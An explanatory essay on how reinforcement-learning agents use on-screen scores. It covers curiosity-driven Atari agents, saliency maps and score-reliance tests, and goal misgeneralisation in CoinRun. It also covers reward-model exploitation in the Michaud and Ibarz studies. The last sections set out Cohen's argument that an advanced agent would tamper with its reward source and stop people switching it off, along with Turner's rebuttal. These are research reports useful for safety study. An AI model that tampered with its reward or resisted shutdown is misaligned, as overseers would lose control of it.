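In the Atari game Bowling, OpenAI's curious agent learned to play better than agents trained directly on the clipped score. Burda and Edwards think the scoreboard kept attracting the agent because it flashes after a strike in a way that is hard to predict. A strike means knocking down all the pins on the first of a turn's two tries, according to the Farama Foundation's documentation.

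The flashing could stay hard to predict even if its rhythm is regular. The agent's observation consists of four pictures spaced four frames apart, covering about a fifth of a second. If the digits stay lit for longer than that, the observation doesn't show when they will go dark.

Flashing can affect what an agent learns. *Mega-Reward* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2019) rewarded agents for gaining control over parts of the screen. The method failed in games that end with a few seconds of flashing, because an agent could change the whole screen by getting itself killed.

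The comparison with reward-trained agents is weaker evidence than it seems, because Bowling's rewards are poorly suited to those agents. *RUDDER* (2018), a study of delayed rewards, notes that Bowling gives a reward only at the end of a turn, which can last more than 200 frames. Xiao, Clark and colleagues (2020) add in *FRESH* that the points for a strike arrive only at the end of the next turn, together with that turn's points.

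Clipping makes this worse. Suppose the agent knocks down nine pins in each of two turns, for 18 points. It receives two rewards, each clipped to 1, for a total of 2. If it instead bowls a strike and then knocks down nine pins, it scores 28 points under ordinary bowling rules, but they arrive as a single reward, which clipping reduces to 1. The agent therefore receives less reward for the better result and has a reason to avoid strikes.

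For Bowling, Xiao and colleagues cite an average score of 70.5 for Double DQN, a reward-trained agent, and about 150 for a human expert. Their own agent, which also used clipped rewards but received extra rewards based on human feedback, averaged 187. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that learns from unclipped rewards and did noticeably better in the game than two rival methods. Even without a flashing scoreboard, a curious agent could outscore an agent whose clipped rewards give it less credit for strikes.

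Other things on the screen besides the scoreboard could also attract an agent to strikes. A strike knocks down all the pins, and a player commenting on Atarimania's *Bowling* page says the bowler "does a little dance" after a strike or spare.

Masking the scoreboard would help separate these explanations, and Song and colleagues ran a test close to this. They masked the displayed score in 18 Atari games so that agents trained without a task reward couldn't get information about that reward. An agent trained with the curiosity reward from Burda and colleagues still averaged 156.2 in Bowling, about as much as the human expert. This was the best Bowling result among the seven intrinsic rewards in the study's main comparison, where RND averaged 77.2.

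This counts against the scoreboard explanation but doesn't settle it. Song and colleagues didn't train the same agent with the score visible, so the display might have improved its play further. They also don't specify which pixels they masked, and they gave every agent an extra map of the parts of the screen it had controlled. In their Pong example, that map includes the displayed score, so they may not have hidden it completely.

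A direct test would train two groups of curious agents that differ only in whether a black box covers the scoreboard. The box should cover it only in the input to the curiosity networks. If it also covered the policy's input, a drop in score might mean that the agent had been using the scoreboard to choose its actions. Nobody appears to have published such a test for Bowling, although the scoreboard is easy to find. The object-locating software presented in *OCAtari* (2023) found Bowling's score display without error.

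If the agents with the box hiding the scoreboard stopped bowling strikes while the others continued, that would strongly support the scoreboard explanation. If both groups bowled equally well, the explanation would be wrong, because the agents would not need the scoreboard. Researchers could also make the scoreboard flash after misses instead of strikes. If the agents then learned to miss, that would show that the flashing attracted them more than the falling pins did.

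### What happened in other games

Burda and colleagues trained curious agents without a task reward in 48 Atari games and used the score only to measure the results. Agents with inverse-dynamics features scored higher than random play in 75% of the games, and agents with random features did so in 70%. Over most of training, the figures were about 71% and 67%. These results are clearly above the roughly 50% expected if curiosity had no effect on the score. But random play is a low standard, and even the agents with inverse-dynamics features failed to beat it in about a quarter of the games.

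In Breakout, the curious agent seems to be drawn mainly to the bricks. Each hit removes a brick and makes the remaining pattern more complicated and harder to predict. OpenAI saw the curiosity reward jump at new arrangements of bricks and when the agent first completed a level. The score display isn't necessary for this, since the curious agent in Song and colleagues' masked version still averaged 145.3.

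The most impressive results came from Super Mario Bros., where Pathak and colleagues had already tried curiosity without a task reward on a smaller scale. Burda and colleagues trained their agent about a hundred times longer, and it passed several levels. When they ran 2,048 parallel copies of the game instead of 128, the agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. New areas are hard to predict, and a player finds them by advancing through the game, so curiosity rewards much the same behaviour as the game's objective does.

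In Pong, where the first side to win 21 points wins the game, OpenAI's curious agent tried to prolong the game against the built-in opponent instead of winning it. Its games grew longer while its score levelled off, which Burda and colleagues interpret as maximising the number of bounces. When curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies eventually lasted so long that the emulator started cycling through background colours and stopped responding. If changes in the score had been the main attraction, both sides should have preferred short rallies, because every point changes the display.

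In some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, a curious agent could do worse than random play. Burda and colleagues suggest that the score may have little to do with what the agent explores, or that the agent may explore badly, but they don't determine which applies to each game. The difference matters because a better curiosity method could fix bad exploration, but could lower the score further if the surprising events were the ones that lose points.

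The score is an imperfect measure of exploration for the same reason. *BYOL-Explore* (2022) also reports Atari agents trained without a task reward. It uses the score as a proxy for interesting behaviour, but in Montezuma's Revenge it counts the rooms visited.

### What the end of a game reveals

An agent can receive information about the task without seeing the score or receiving a task reward. Atari software normally sends the learning algorithm a signal when a game ends, and the algorithm counts no rewards after that point. Many games end when the player runs out of lives, so the signal indicates which outcomes the designer regards as failure.

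Burda and colleagues give the example of an agent that earns 1 for every step it stays alive and 0 when it dies. The reward does not include points, but it is enough for a high score in Breakout, where the agent breaks more bricks the longer it survives. With a discount rate of 0.99, staying alive forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, while dying after ten steps is worth about 9.6. If the agent earned −1 per step instead, it would try to die as quickly as possible.

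A reward based on squared prediction error is never negative, so an agent that receives the end-of-game signal always has a reason to stay alive. Its success might then come from avoiding death and have little to do with curiosity. Burda and colleagues removed the signal to rule this out, and noted that earlier experiments without a task reward had neglected the problem.

Without the signal, death only returns the agent to the start, as it does for the curiosity reward in RND. Suppose the agent earns 1 per step in a new part of the game and 0.1 per step in the familiar opening, which takes 50 steps to replay. Dying then reduces its reward by 0.9 per step for 50 steps, or about 36 in total after discounting, compared with 100 if it lost all later rewards. If the opening is as surprising as the rest of the game, dying does not reduce its reward.

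The agents still learned to avoid dying, because dying returned them to the start of the game, which they had seen so often that they could predict it. In Breakout, for example, losing the last life restores the full wall of bricks. Removing the signal therefore still leaves an incentive to survive, but that incentive comes from the agent's own ability to predict the game.

### Whether game designers reward novelty

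Burda and colleagues attribute most of these results to game design. Designers want to keep players interested, so they introduce new places and challenges as players improve, and often award points for reaching them. An agent that looks for novelty would then score points even if the game didn't display the score.

One argument for this explanation is that the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on the task reward. Song and colleagues point out that if researchers reversed the sign of a game's rewards, an agent trained only on intrinsic reward would probably do worse than random play, because it would behave as before and the same behaviour would now lose points. A high score therefore depends on what the designer chose to reward as well as on how well the agent explores.

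Matusch, Ba and Hafner provide some quantitative evidence in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards* (2020). They recorded the behaviour of up to seven agents in each of Breakout, Seaquest, Montezuma's Revenge and a Minecraft task. For each of the 26 combinations of agent and game, they calculated three intrinsic rewards and compared them with the task reward and with similarity to human play. They measured this similarity by how many of the same images the agent and human players had seen.

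| Intrinsic reward | Correlation with human similarity | Correlation with task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of pictures (input entropy) | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |

The researchers shrank each picture to 8 by 8 pixels with four brightness levels, which is too coarse to show individual digits, so the correlation with task reward is unlikely to come from changing scores. That correlation is only moderate, and some of it would arise simply because the agents included one that did nothing and had the lowest values on every measure. The higher correlations with human play fit the idea that games lead people through a variety of scenes. They may also result partly from how similarity to human play was measured, because an agent that sees more kinds of pictures has more chances to match one that a person saw.

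Designers also choose how to display success, so the scoreboard explanation for Bowling could be a special case of the game-design explanation. A flashing scoreboard celebrates a strike for human players, and its novelty may also attract a curious agent. If the novelty comes from the display, hiding the score should remove the agent's reason to score, but if it comes from the game itself, hiding the score should make little difference. The masked results in Breakout and Bowling favour the game itself as the source, though neither game has a published comparison with and without the display.

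The game-design explanation is also hard to refute, because one can explain a failure such as Atlantis by saying that the designer didn't reward novelty in that game. A stronger test would be to measure how much novelty each game offers along its scoring path before training any agent, and then predict from that which games a curious agent will play well.

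## Looking at the score and relying on it

An agent trained on the task reward is rewarded for points directly, so it doesn't need new digits as an incentive, as the curious agent in Bowling may have. Most such agents still have the score in their input and may learn to use it to choose actions. Researchers have looked for this mainly with saliency maps, which show the parts of the input that most affect a network's output, and these maps have often highlighted the score. But to find out whether an agent relies on the score, researchers need to change the digits and see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

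### Making a saliency map

The simplest saliency maps use the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed very slightly. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found such maps hard to interpret and blurred patches of the screen instead. Their method works as follows:

1. The network receives the current picture and gives each action a rating. (A further calculation turns these ratings, u, into probabilities.)
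2. The researchers blur a small patch of the picture, which hides exactly where things are within it.
3. The network rates the actions again, which gives new ratings u′.
4. The saliency of the patch is half the squared difference, S = ½‖u − u′‖².
5. The researchers repeat this for patches centred every five pixels and colour the picture according to the results.

Suppose the ratings for left, right and fire are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5, and blurring the score changes them to 1.4, 1.2 and 0.5. The saliency of the score is then ½(0.36 + 0.04) = 0.2.

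Greydanus and colleagues made a second map the same way for the network's estimate of future reward. Agents of this type use that estimate only for learning, so a region can be salient in the second map without affecting which action the agent chooses. A scoreboard is a likely example, because the score can indicate how much of the game is left.

### What the map leaves out

High saliency doesn't always mean a change in behaviour, because the probabilities of the actions depend only on the differences between their ratings. If blurring a patch raised all three ratings in the example by 1, its saliency would be 1.5, over seven times as high as before, but the agent's behaviour wouldn't change.

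Even when the probabilities change, the map shows only how strongly the network responded. If blurring the score has a large effect, the network may have been reading the number, or it may only have been detecting that some digits had changed. It may also have responded badly to the blur itself. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) point out in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* that blurring alters the picture without altering the game, so the network receives inputs that the game could not have produced.

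A feature can also have low saliency even though the agent relies on it. If a timer and the background both indicate how far the agent has travelled, blurring one may change little because the other is still visible.

Saliency maps for Pong agents can be misleading. The computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work on agents that used the opponent's paddle to estimate where the ball was. Their saliency maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which made it look as if the agents were tracking everything that mattered. Researchers discovered the agents' reliance on the opponent's paddle by hiding the opponent or changing how it moved, which made the agents play worse.

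### Hint pixels

Saliency maps can still reveal a cue a network depends on heavily. Greydanus and colleagues tested this by adding "hint pixels" to the top of the screen in three Atari games. The pixels encoded the action a strong expert agent was most likely to take. They trained one group of agents to imitate the expert with these hints, and a control group with random values in the same pixels.

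After three million frames, all the agents scored at or above the human baseline, and the researchers couldn't distinguish the two groups by watching them play. The saliency maps clearly distinguished them, because only the agents with useful hints depended on the hint pixels. The control group shows that the maps didn't highlight these pixels merely because they kept changing.

The researchers also showed videos of two Breakout agents, one from each group, to 31 students. Without saliency maps, 48% of the students thought the agent using hints had the more robust strategy, and 36% chose the control agent. With the maps, 26% chose the agent using hints and 58% chose the control agent.

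This is the easiest kind of case for a saliency map. The hints showed the right action at every step, and the agents learned by imitation instead of from reward. A scoreboard is a weaker cue, and other parts of the screen may carry the same information.

### A timer instead of the level

Sonic the Hedgehog provides the clearest evidence that an agent can learn from a status display alone. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) introduced a benchmark of 58 levels from three Sonic games, 47 for training and 11 for testing. The agent earns reward for moving to the right. Reaching the end of a level earns it 9,000, plus up to 1,000 for speed.

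In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on the 47 Sonic levels until they earned a reward of 5,000. Saliency maps highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the top left corner, along with background objects such as clouds. The researchers then trained an agent that received only the scoreboard. It also reached 5,000, although it could not see Sonic, the ground or any enemies.

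This is possible because the levels are almost deterministic, so an agent can memorise a sequence of actions that works. It then only needs to know which step it has reached:

π(t) = aₜ

Here aₜ is the action that worked at step t. If there is a pit four seconds into a level, the agent can learn to jump when the timer shows 0:04, whether or not it can see the pit. On a new level, it would jump at 0:04 even if the pit were somewhere else.

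The benchmark randomly delays actions by one frame with probability 1/4, but this isn't enough to make memorised actions useless. Nichol and colleagues wrote a script called JERK that doesn't use the screen and increasingly repeats the action sequences that have earned the most reward. It averaged 1,904 on the test levels after practising on each of them. With the same amount of practice, PPO, a standard learning method that uses the screen, averaged 1,489, although Rainbow reached 2,749.

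The timer alone can't explain everything the scoreboard-only agent did. The timer counts whole seconds, while the agent acts about 15 times a second. The timer also starts at 0:00 in every level, so it doesn't show which of the 47 levels the agent is playing. The agent may have learned a routine of running and jumping that works moderately well everywhere. It may also have used the displayed counts of points and rings to tell the levels apart later on. Song and colleagues don't distinguish between these possibilities.

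To test whether the scoreboard harmed performance on new levels, they covered it with a black rectangle during training. The average test reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 with a larger one, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs. The scoreboard seems to have made the agents somewhat worse at new levels. But if training reward was 5,000 throughout, covering the scoreboard closed only 2% to 3% of the gap between training and test reward. Most of the failure to generalise had other causes, perhaps including the highlighted background objects.

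These experiments show that an agent can learn from the scoreboard alone, and that agents trained without it generalise slightly better. They don't directly measure how much an ordinary, fully trained agent uses the display. To measure that, researchers would have to change the scoreboard while such an agent was playing.

### False scores in Amidar

Atrey and colleagues did this in Amidar, an Atari game similar to Pac-Man in which the player must travel along every passage of a board while avoiding enemies. They trained an agent for 40 million steps with A2C, a common learning method, using the network design from the 2015 DQN agent. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. To explain this, they suggested that the agent might have learned to associate a rising score with reward, or that it might have built a lookup table linking each score to an action.

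They tested the lookup explanation with Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers change individual parts of a game's state. They altered the displayed score in four ways:

- Intermittent reset: the score went back to 0 every 5 to 20 steps.
- Random: the score changed to a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps.
- Fixed: the score stayed at one number between 0 and 200 for the whole game.
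- Decreasing: the score started at 3,000 and fell by 1 to 20 at every step.

For each change, they averaged the reward and the saliency of the score over 50 samples of the first 1,000 steps. All four changes affected the reward, usually because the agent died early. Yet the saliency of the score stayed very close to its level in the unaltered game, so the map looked much the same whether the agent was playing well or badly.

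Atrey and colleagues also measured how closely changes in reward matched changes in saliency. For one type of map, which hides whole objects, the correlations ranged from 0.041 to 0.274. They write that all but one of these were statistically insignificant, but in their table only the correlation for the fixed score is insignificant. The error hardly affects their argument, because even a correlation of 0.274 accounts for less than 8% of the variation.

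This is good evidence that the agent relied on the display, though the study appears to have used only one trained agent for each game. It is weaker evidence that the agent used a lookup table, choosing each move by the score. In that case, a fixed score should have been about as harmful as a random one, since both remove the information. But the researchers single out the resets and random scores as the changes that degraded performance. Performance may have dropped partly because the digits jumped in ways the agent had never encountered.

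A more specific test would show the agent, early in the game, a score it normally reaches later. If the agent uses a lookup table, it should start making the moves for that later stage.

Few researchers have checked their interpretations even this far. Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found that 11 of them used saliency maps to make claims about agents' behaviour, 46 claims in all. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of what the agent was doing, but only three came with further experimental evidence. For one of these, researchers suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they placed an extra pellet beside it. The agent went past without eating it.

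In one of the untested claims, Zahavy and colleagues suggested in 2016 that a DQN agent playing Breakout was using the score to estimate future reward, because their saliency maps highlighted it. They noted that when a player clears the first wall of bricks, the game presents an identical wall, and only the accumulated score distinguishes the two screens. They thought the agent might therefore struggle on the second screen. They proposed training an agent without the score pixels, but didn't report doing so.

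### Using a score without valuing it

An agent can rely on a score without valuing it, as a cook relies on a kitchen clock. An agent that follows a lookup table uses the score only as an input. It turns left when the score reads 120 because turning left then used to bring reward, and it would have learned the same turn from a display that counted down. An agent that valued the score would choose actions for their effect on the digits. Changing the digits could alter either agent's behaviour, so reliance alone doesn't show whether the score is a goal.

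Pong agents are a clearer example of using a score as context. Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf (2024), in *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics*, trained 50 agents on a version of the game with two balls. An agent earned a point when the ordinary ball passed the opponent. It also earned a point for hitting the extra ball and lost one for missing it. The researchers then sent both balls towards the agent at once, too far apart for it to hit both.

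They repeated the same 100 situations with every combination of displayed scores, from 0 to 40 for the agent and 0 to 20 for the opponent. The 861 combinations gave 86,100 trials for each agent. Because the balls followed the same paths each time, any systematic difference between combinations must have come from the digits.

The displayed scores affected which ball the agents hit, but the effect varied between agents. One group mostly chose the ordinary ball until its own score approached 40, then tended to choose the extra ball. The game ended at 41, so these agents may have learned to behave differently near the end. For another group, the choice depended on whether the opponent's score was above or below 10.

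These patterns fit a clock or context cue better than a general preference for high scores, which would not explain how agents responded to the opponent's score. Beylier and colleagues put each agent's results on a common scale before comparing them, so the published patterns don't show how large the effects were.

### Reward models that read the score

A reward model can rely on the score too. The Seaquest model that Michaud and colleagues trained depended on the score display. Their Breakout model followed the ball instead, because Breakout updates its score display a step too late to help.

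A reward model that relies on the score display should perform worse when the display is hidden. Michaud and colleagues tested this by training agents with PPO on each learned reward model, with the score either visible or hidden. The reward models had all learned from pictures that included the score. For comparison, they also trained agents on the true reward. The table gives the points each agent earned.

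| Game | Score display | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Visible | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout | Hidden | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest | Visible | 1,746 | 712 |
| Seaquest | Hidden | 934 | 540 |

Hiding the score made the Seaquest model's predictions much noisier but left the Breakout model's predictions unchanged. Yet the agent trained on the learned reward lost a smaller share of its points in Seaquest (24%) than in Breakout (37%). A noisy reward can still favour roughly the right behaviour, so inaccurate predictions don't necessarily produce a bad agent.

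Agents trained on the true reward earned 28% fewer points in Breakout and 47% fewer in Seaquest when the score was hidden, even though their reward hadn't changed. They may have been using the display. But the table gives no measure of variation between runs, so chance could explain some of the difference.

Michaud and colleagues found a stranger shortcut in a small grid where an agent earned 1 for reaching a goal square. The agent covered the goal when it arrived, and the reward model learned to predict a reward whenever no goal was visible. A saliency map showed which picture the model was using, but the researchers had to construct artificial examples to discover the rule. When they removed the goal, the model predicted a reward of nearly 1. When they added a second goal and placed the agent on one of them, it predicted nearly 0.

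Agents trained on this faulty reward still did almost as well as agents trained on the true one, even in a version with two goals. The fault would matter if an agent could remove the goal without reaching it, because the agent would then receive a high predicted reward for making the task impossible.

### Blanking the score

Michaud and colleagues recommend removing the score display when testing reward learning in Atari games, because reading the score is much easier than learning what counts as success. Researchers who train agents from human preferences were already doing this. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which showed better play. They trained a reward model to predict the answers with the formula

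P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the model predicts for the two clips. If the model gives one clip a total of 2 and the other a total of 1, it predicts a 73% chance that the person will prefer the first.

In many of their experiments, a program took the person's place and chose whichever clip earned more reward in the game. With the score visible, the reward model could often have learned to predict these choices from the changing digits without learning anything about the game. Christiano and colleagues therefore blanked out the score. They also blanked out the number of enemy ships in Beam Rider and the speedometer in Enduro, a racing game, because these displays carry similar information.

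They also withheld the signals for a lost life and the end of a game, which would have revealed what to avoid, so the agent experienced one continuous game. For most games, the program that compared clips applied a penalty when a game ended, and the reward model had to learn the penalty from the comparisons.

Blanking out the score stops the reward model and the agent from reading it directly, but it can't remove every sign of success. In Breakout, for example, the gaps in the wall show which bricks the player has hit, and a designer can't blank out the bricks because they are essential to the game.

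Blanking also doesn't stop an agent from exploiting mistakes in the reward model. Ibarz and colleagues blanked the score too. In one set of experiments, they took reward models from successful runs, stopped updating them and used them to train new agents. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose during training while the real score fell sharply, because the new agents found harmful behaviour to which the model gave high reward.

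Christiano and colleagues saw a similar failure in Pong when they collected comparisons only at the start of training. Some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them. This failure, which didn't require a visible score, led to extremely long rallies.

Continuing to collect comparisons during training helped in both studies, because people could mark the new behaviour as bad once it appeared. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when they stopped updating the reward model. Continued feedback corrects the reward model when an agent finds behaviour that the model rates too highly, which is a different problem from the easy input shortcut that blanking removes.

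### Playing altered games

Recent studies have extended the method used in Amidar to many more games, mostly by altering the rules, objects and colours instead of the score. *HackAtari* (2024) introduced software with 50 variations on 16 Atari games. By 2025, Blüml and colleagues had expanded the set to at least 224 variations on 33 games. The software changes a game by overwriting parts of the console's memory while the game runs.

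Most of the variations should make the game easier. In one version of Freeway, the road-crossing game, all the cars stand still. In one version of Pong, the opponent stops moving after it returns the ball. An agent that tracks the ball should do at least as well as before, but an agent that uses the opponent's paddle to locate the ball loses that cue.

Blüml and colleagues tested several kinds of agent on 15 altered games and compared them with about 130 people. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played both the original and the altered version. People did much better on 11 of the altered games, somewhat better on two, and worse on Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. IMPALA held up best among the agents that learned from pixels, but it lost more than half of its performance on 10 of the 15 games.

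The researchers conclude that agents consistently rely on shortcuts. But they chose these 15 variations partly because most agents did badly on them and they expected people to do well. The comparison therefore shows that such failures exist in many games, but it exaggerates how often an agent would fail on a randomly chosen variation.

Later results from an overlapping group suggest that the choice of variation matters a lot. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) tested several agents on HackAtari variations of 10 games. A PPO agent that learned from pixels lost only 7% of its performance. Two agents that received lists of objects and their screen positions lost 30% and 62%. When the researchers gave positions relative to the player's character instead, the losses fell to 4% and 7%.

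The same pixel-based agent lost 88% when the researchers shifted the picture by trimming some of its empty border, even though the game was unchanged and all the useful information was still visible. So if an agent does worse when a test changes the digits of the score, it may have been using the number, but it may also be sensitive to any unfamiliar picture. A good control would change a similar number of pixels in a part of the screen that carries no information about the score.

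Researchers have also begun to test game-playing models that receive information about reward as text. *AtariBench* (2026) evaluates vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input, on short stretches of Atari play. One experiment removed the written notices of rewards, lost lives and resets, and compared scores in four games over ten runs each. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about the same without the notices. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash did significantly worse in two games, falling from 2.3 to 1.5 in Breakout and from −9.0 to −11.8 in Fishing Derby.

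These results suggest that the older model made some use of the notices, but the study didn't correct for making eight comparisons. The test also didn't remove all information about reward, because the software still used rewards to choose which clips of earlier play to show the models.

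## Whether the agent pursues the task or the sign of reward

An agent may rely on a displayed score without pursuing it. In ordinary play, an agent that pursues points and one that pursues a higher number on the display would behave alike and earn the same reward, so watching them would not show which goal each had learned in training.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example of this ambiguity comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and touching it earned the reward. When researchers later moved the coin, the trained agents often ran past it to the end of the level, still jumping over obstacles competently, because they had learned to go right.

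Reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end earned identical rewards on every training level, so the reward couldn't determine which goal the agent learned. That had to depend on something else, such as which rule was easier for the network to learn. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) adds that the outcome can depend on which strategies the agent happens to explore first.

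Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, had suggested experiments of this kind in *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* (2019). He proposed training an agent where several simple goals explain the reward equally well, then testing it where those goals lead to different behaviour.

An agent could also try to resolve the ambiguity itself. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen, another AI safety researcher, discusses a similar game with a star instead of a coin. Cohen thinks a capable agent that finds the star on the left should try the goal it considers more likely, see whether a reward follows, and change its behaviour if none does. Cohen suspects that the agents in such experiments can't do this because they no longer see their reward after training. Cohen's main argument is about what an agent that still sees its reward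 would learn by experimenting.

### The number on the box

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) describes a hypothetical box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the box, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the number the program reads as its reward. The displayed number is always accurate, so the designers have made no mistake about what to measure.

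The agent has to work out what earns reward, and at least two hypotheses fit its experience:

- Box hypothesis: the reward equals the number on the box.
- Camera hypothesis: the reward equals the number the camera sees.

As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, both hypotheses predict every past reward perfectly. By Bayes' rule, the agent's experience then leaves their relative probability unchanged:

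P(camera | experience) / P(box | experience) = P(camera) / P(box)

If the agent initially considers the box hypothesis nine times as likely, it will still do so after a million rewards.

The agent can test whether its reward is the number on the box or the number its camera sees by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.6, the box hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.6 and the camera hypothesis predicts 1. The agent receives 1, so it rejects the box hypothesis. Cohen explains in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* that the agent would from then on try to maximise the number its camera sees.

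The camera does determine the agent's reward, so the agent hasn't made an error here. The designers meant the reward as a message about the state of the world, but Cohen and colleagues argue that an agent can always conclude that sending the message is what matters. No observation can refute the hypothesis that reward comes from the last step in the chain, although an experiment can refute the box hypothesis. A better camera would only change which step the agent has to interfere with.

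### The premises

The conclusion depends on six assumptions, which Cohen goes through in the Hear This Idea interview:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it understands that information can be worth paying for.
3. It has no strong initial bias towards the hypothesis that its designers intended.
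4. Experiments that separate the hypotheses are cheap.
5. The agent's possible actions are rich enough that some plan would give it secure control over its reward.
6. If such a plan can succeed against human opposition, an agent much more capable than people will probably succeed with it.

Cohen defends the assumption about hypotheses with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, the agent has to use its first few attempts at each game to work out what brings reward. An agent that only repeats one memorised routine doesn't need to work this out, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

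The assumption about bias also fails for some capable agents. An agent that does useful work in the world must already understand cameras and computers, so the hypothesis that its reward depends on what those devices record requires little extra detail. A chess program doesn't need that knowledge. For it, "I get reward when I win" is a far simpler hypothesis than "I am on a planet where a computer simulates chess, and I get reward when that computer records a win", and a rational program would ignore the more complicated one.

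An interviewer asks whether designers could create the right bias in training by covering the camera a few times and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replies that this would require some signal, such as a button. The camera hypothesis then becomes "what the camera sees, unless someone presses the button", which is only slightly more complicated. Many such exceptions might make the camera hypothesis too complicated for the agent to consider, and Cohen would like researchers to examine this.

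Whether an experiment is worthwhile depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose doing the task earns 0.6 per step, while a paper with a 1 on it would earn 1 per step if the camera hypothesis is right. Testing this takes one step in which the agent earns nothing, so it gives up 0.6. With a discount rate of 0.99, an extra 0.4 at every later step is worth 0.4 × 0.99/0.01, or 39.6. The test is worthwhile if the agent gives the camera hypothesis more than about a 1.5% chance. If the agent counts only its next five rewards, including the one it gives up, the possible gain falls to 1.6 and the threshold rises to 37.5%.

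This calculation leaves out the people watching. If they switch the agent off when they see the paper, it loses future rewards worth about 59, more than it could gain. A far-sighted agent would therefore tamper openly only if it could also stop people from interfering, which is why the argument depends on the two assumptions about power. For the same reason, Cohen doubts that the argument applies to agents that are only moderately advanced. But an agent that learns by trial and error might not foresee being switched off, so it might tamper anyway.

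### Reward as a cause of behaviour

AI safety researcher Alex Turner disputes an idea behind many such arguments, that training on reward produces an agent that wants reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues that reward changes how an agent makes decisions but doesn't necessarily make the agent pursue reward.

Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each reward strengthens whatever computations led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Later the robot learns that the button causes the reward, and considers pressing it. Turner doubts it would, because none of its earlier decisions aimed at the button, so training has strengthened its tendency to deal with rubbish rather than a tendency to seek button presses. A robot that cares about clearing up rubbish may even predict that pressing the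 button would turn it into a button-presser, and avoid it for that reason. Turner thinks many people refuse addictive drugs for much the same reason.

The mathematics of a simple learning method supports part of this. Suppose an agent tampers with probability p and otherwise does the task, and that training directly adjusts its preference between the two. The average push towards tampering is proportional to

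p(1 − p)(R_tamper − R_task)

where R_tamper and R_task are the rewards for the two behaviours. If tampering pays 10 more than the task and p is 1/2, the push is 2.5. If p is one in a billion, the push is about 0.00000001. In a million attempts, such an agent has only about a 0.1% chance of tampering even once. If p is zero, the size of the reward makes no difference, because an agent can't learn from a reward it never receives. Training on other behaviour could still make tampering more likely by changing weights that the two behaviours share, but not because tampering pays well.

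Turner also rejects the argument that training must produce reward-seekers because it selects for high reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in sight, training selects as strongly for reaching red objects as for reaching the goal. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people don't make that their aim in life.

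This conflicts with a common description of reinforcement learning. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), for example, describes training as a search for a policy that maximises expected reward. That can be a fair description of the search but not of the policy it finds. In CoinRun, the training process searched for high reward but produced agents that ran to the right.

A note added to the essay in 2023 restricts Turner's conclusion to methods such as PPO, which adjust a policy directly instead of planning with a model of the world. Turner accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent that explicitly plans for maximum reward, would take control of its reward. He also expects capable agents to care about reward to some extent, but not as their main goal. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* (2023) makes a weaker claim, that current training doesn't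 necessarily produce a system that acts to maximise its reward function. The coin experiment is enough to support this weaker claim, but it doesn't show that reward-seeking is unlikely, as Turner's stronger claim requires.

### Replies from agents that must find out their goal

Cohen replies by returning to the agent that plays unfamiliar video games. Each game rewards something different, so the agent can't use one fixed goal for all of them. It needs some observation that indicates how well it is doing, and the score is the obvious choice. If the agent treats the score as evidence of what to aim for, it has a reason to interfere with its view of the score. Cohen makes the same argument about an assistant that learns from hearing a user say "perfect". It could seek the word, or even the microphone signal, instead of the user's satisfaction.

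In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen argues that part of the disagreement is about wording. In Turner's description, a chess program may simply want to win, while Cohen describes the same program as strongly biased towards the hypothesis that winning is what earns reward. Cohen prefers this wording because it draws attention to the bias, which a designer would have to create and might fail to create. Cohen also finds it implausible that an agent could become far better than any person at getting reward without trying to get it.

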